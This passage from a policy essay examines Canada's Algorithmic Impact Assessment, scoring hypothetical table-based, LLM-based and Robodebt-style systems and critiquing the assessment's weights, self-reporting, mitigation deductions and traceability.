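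|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two experts |

Higher levels can also require more human involvement in decisions. At every level, the department must test and monitor the system, offer people a way to challenge its decisions, and publish the completed questionnaire.

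The current enquiry desk is probably out of scope because it gives general information and makes no decisions about individual claimants. In a hypothetical second version, a Canadian office uses the desk's answers to decide which claims a caseworker reviews first. The table below gives invented but plausible scores for both versions and for a rules-based program like Robodebt that raises debts automatically.

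| Area of the questionnaire | Maximum | Table, sorting claims | LLM, sorting claims | Simple rule, raising debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Data | 55 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **169** | **39** | **48** | **95** |
| **Share and level** | | **23%, Level I** | **28%, Level II** | **56%, Level III** |

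The LLM scores higher than the table because the questions about the algorithm include whether the way it reaches its outputs can be explained. In this example, the difference is just enough to require a peer review. The debt rule is as simple as the table but scores far higher because it uses personal data and makes decisions that affect people's income and are hard to reverse.

The maximum scores limit how much the technology can affect a system's risk level. The system and algorithm areas are worth 32 points together, or 19% of the total, while each level covers about 25%. If two systems differ only in those two areas, their risk scores can't put them more than one level apart. Replacing a table with an LLM could therefore never move a harmless use to the top level. That limit seems right for an enquiry desk, but it might be too strict for a system whose danger comes mainly from what the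 model can do.

Published assessments fit this pattern. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rates a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work at Level I, with 30 points, no peer review and no duty to notify clients. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II.

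### Mitigation points

The department answers another 41 questions about how it reduces the risks, for example by consulting people, checking data for bias and keeping audit trails. The answers are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these, or 62 points, may deduct 15% from its risk score.

The deduction lowers the LLM desk's score from 48 to 40.8, or 24% of the maximum, so the desk returns to Level I and no longer needs a peer review. With 61 mitigation points, the office would get no deduction. The same deduction would lower the debt rule's score from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and move the rule from Level III to Level II.

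Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but a good consultation or privacy assessment wouldn't have made Robodebt's averaging lawful. A department can also earn 62 points without taking any of the measures that would prevent the most likely harm.

### Can anyone trust the answers?

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself. The questionnaire covers whether the project needs new legal authority, which Robodebt needed and didn't have. An honest answer would have exposed this before the scheme started, but it might not have stopped the scheme, because the Australian government already had legal advice that new authority was needed and went ahead anyway.

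Canada's main safeguard is peer review. Reviewers first check the answers against the documents and confirm the impact level, and they should not continue until the department has corrected any discrepancies. But Level I projects need no review, so a department that understates its risks enough to be rated Level I can avoid the check that would have revealed the error. Publishing the answers helps a little because journalists and advocacy groups can read them, but outsiders seldom have the documents needed to check them.

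The treatment of missing information makes this worse. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score means few precautions, but for risk questions it counts ignorance as low risk. An office that bought its LLM from a secretive supplier could get a lower risk score than one that had studied the same model carefully.

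The weights are also a matter of judgement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the Treasury Board set the points for each question by considering its importance relative to the others. That process doesn't show that using personal data, for example, deserves a particular number of points. The scale also changes between versions. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score means little without the version number. The officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

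Still, any method that combines several factors has to weigh them, and published weights are easier to criticise than an expert's overall impression. A better objection is that the weights are the same for every project. Piorkowski and colleagues want a summary score to give a factor more weight when it matters more to how the system is used. Reliability, for instance, should count for more in an emergency service than in a system that sorts routine mail.

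Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, thinks many risk assessments have become a "checklist placebo" and wants assessors to estimate the probability and cost of specific events instead. Because harm to people's rights is difficult to price, he suggests predicting how regulators would punish it. This would help a company estimate its own losses, but a fine can be much smaller than the harm.

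Estimates are also easy to get wrong. In one of his examples, four of the five people in a data set are 20 years old, and he puts the chance of identifying one of those four from her age at 20%, when it should be 25%.

Evidence on how well Canada's scores work is scarce. No evaluation cited here compares them with later complaints, successful appeals or money wrongly withheld, so it is unclear whether Level III systems do more harm than Level I systems. It is also uncertain how well departments comply, since the Secretariat lists increasing and verifying their compliance as a goal in the *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*.

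### Risk that isn't in the software

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, doubts that better questions or weights would solve the problem. He argues that risk is "a dynamic outcome of interaction" between the software, the institutions that run it and the people who respond to it, rather than a fixed property of the system. For Paz, the complexity that matters is that of the whole arrangement, even when the program itself is very simple.

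He expects organisations to adapt to any classification. They may split a product into parts that each stay below a threshold, or shift a risky function to a customer. Harm then moves where regulators aren't looking, while compliance appears to improve. He recommends that regulators map who makes which decisions and under what incentives, simulate a rule's effects before adopting it, and revise it as people respond.

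Robodebt supports the first part of this argument. The averaging caused harm in combination with tax data, the removal of staff checks and the demand that people prove their innocence. The same formula would have been fairly harmless if caseworkers had only used it to choose which files to examine. The case for simulation is less developed. Paz argues mainly from the general theory of complex systems, and a model of how a benefits office will behave could easily be wrong. Regulators also still need a way to decide which arrangements to map first. Paz accepts that risk assessment has a place in this, and Canada's questionnaire could serve as a first filter.

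The directive partly allows for change over time. Departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Adding a free-text box would require an update. It is less clear whether an update would be required if a supplier replaced the table with an LLM that gives the same answers, because the desk's functionality and scope would stay the same.

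### Tracing an answer

An LLM may make some legal duties harder to meet than another system with the same use would. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that LLMs violate basic norms of security engineering, including the norm that developers should understand every component. He thinks that replacing them with symbolic AI, which includes rules-based systems, would remove most of the weaknesses. His low opinion of LLMs as programmers relies on older studies and is out of date, but his argument about understanding components doesn't depend on it.

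Ludvigsen also finds that both kinds of AI have trouble with traceability. The difficulty depends on what the law requires someone to trace. A log of each question, the answer and the software version is as easy to keep for the LLM as for the table. Explaining why the desk gave a particular answer is much harder with the LLM than with the table. The LLM can generate a reason if someone asks, but that reason is another output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

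Canada's mitigation questions cover both audit trails and the reasons a system gives for its decisions, so an office that uses an LLM may find it harder to earn the 62 points. Traceability is of limited use, however, if nobody acts on the findings. Robodebt ran for four years even though officials could trace every calculation by hand.
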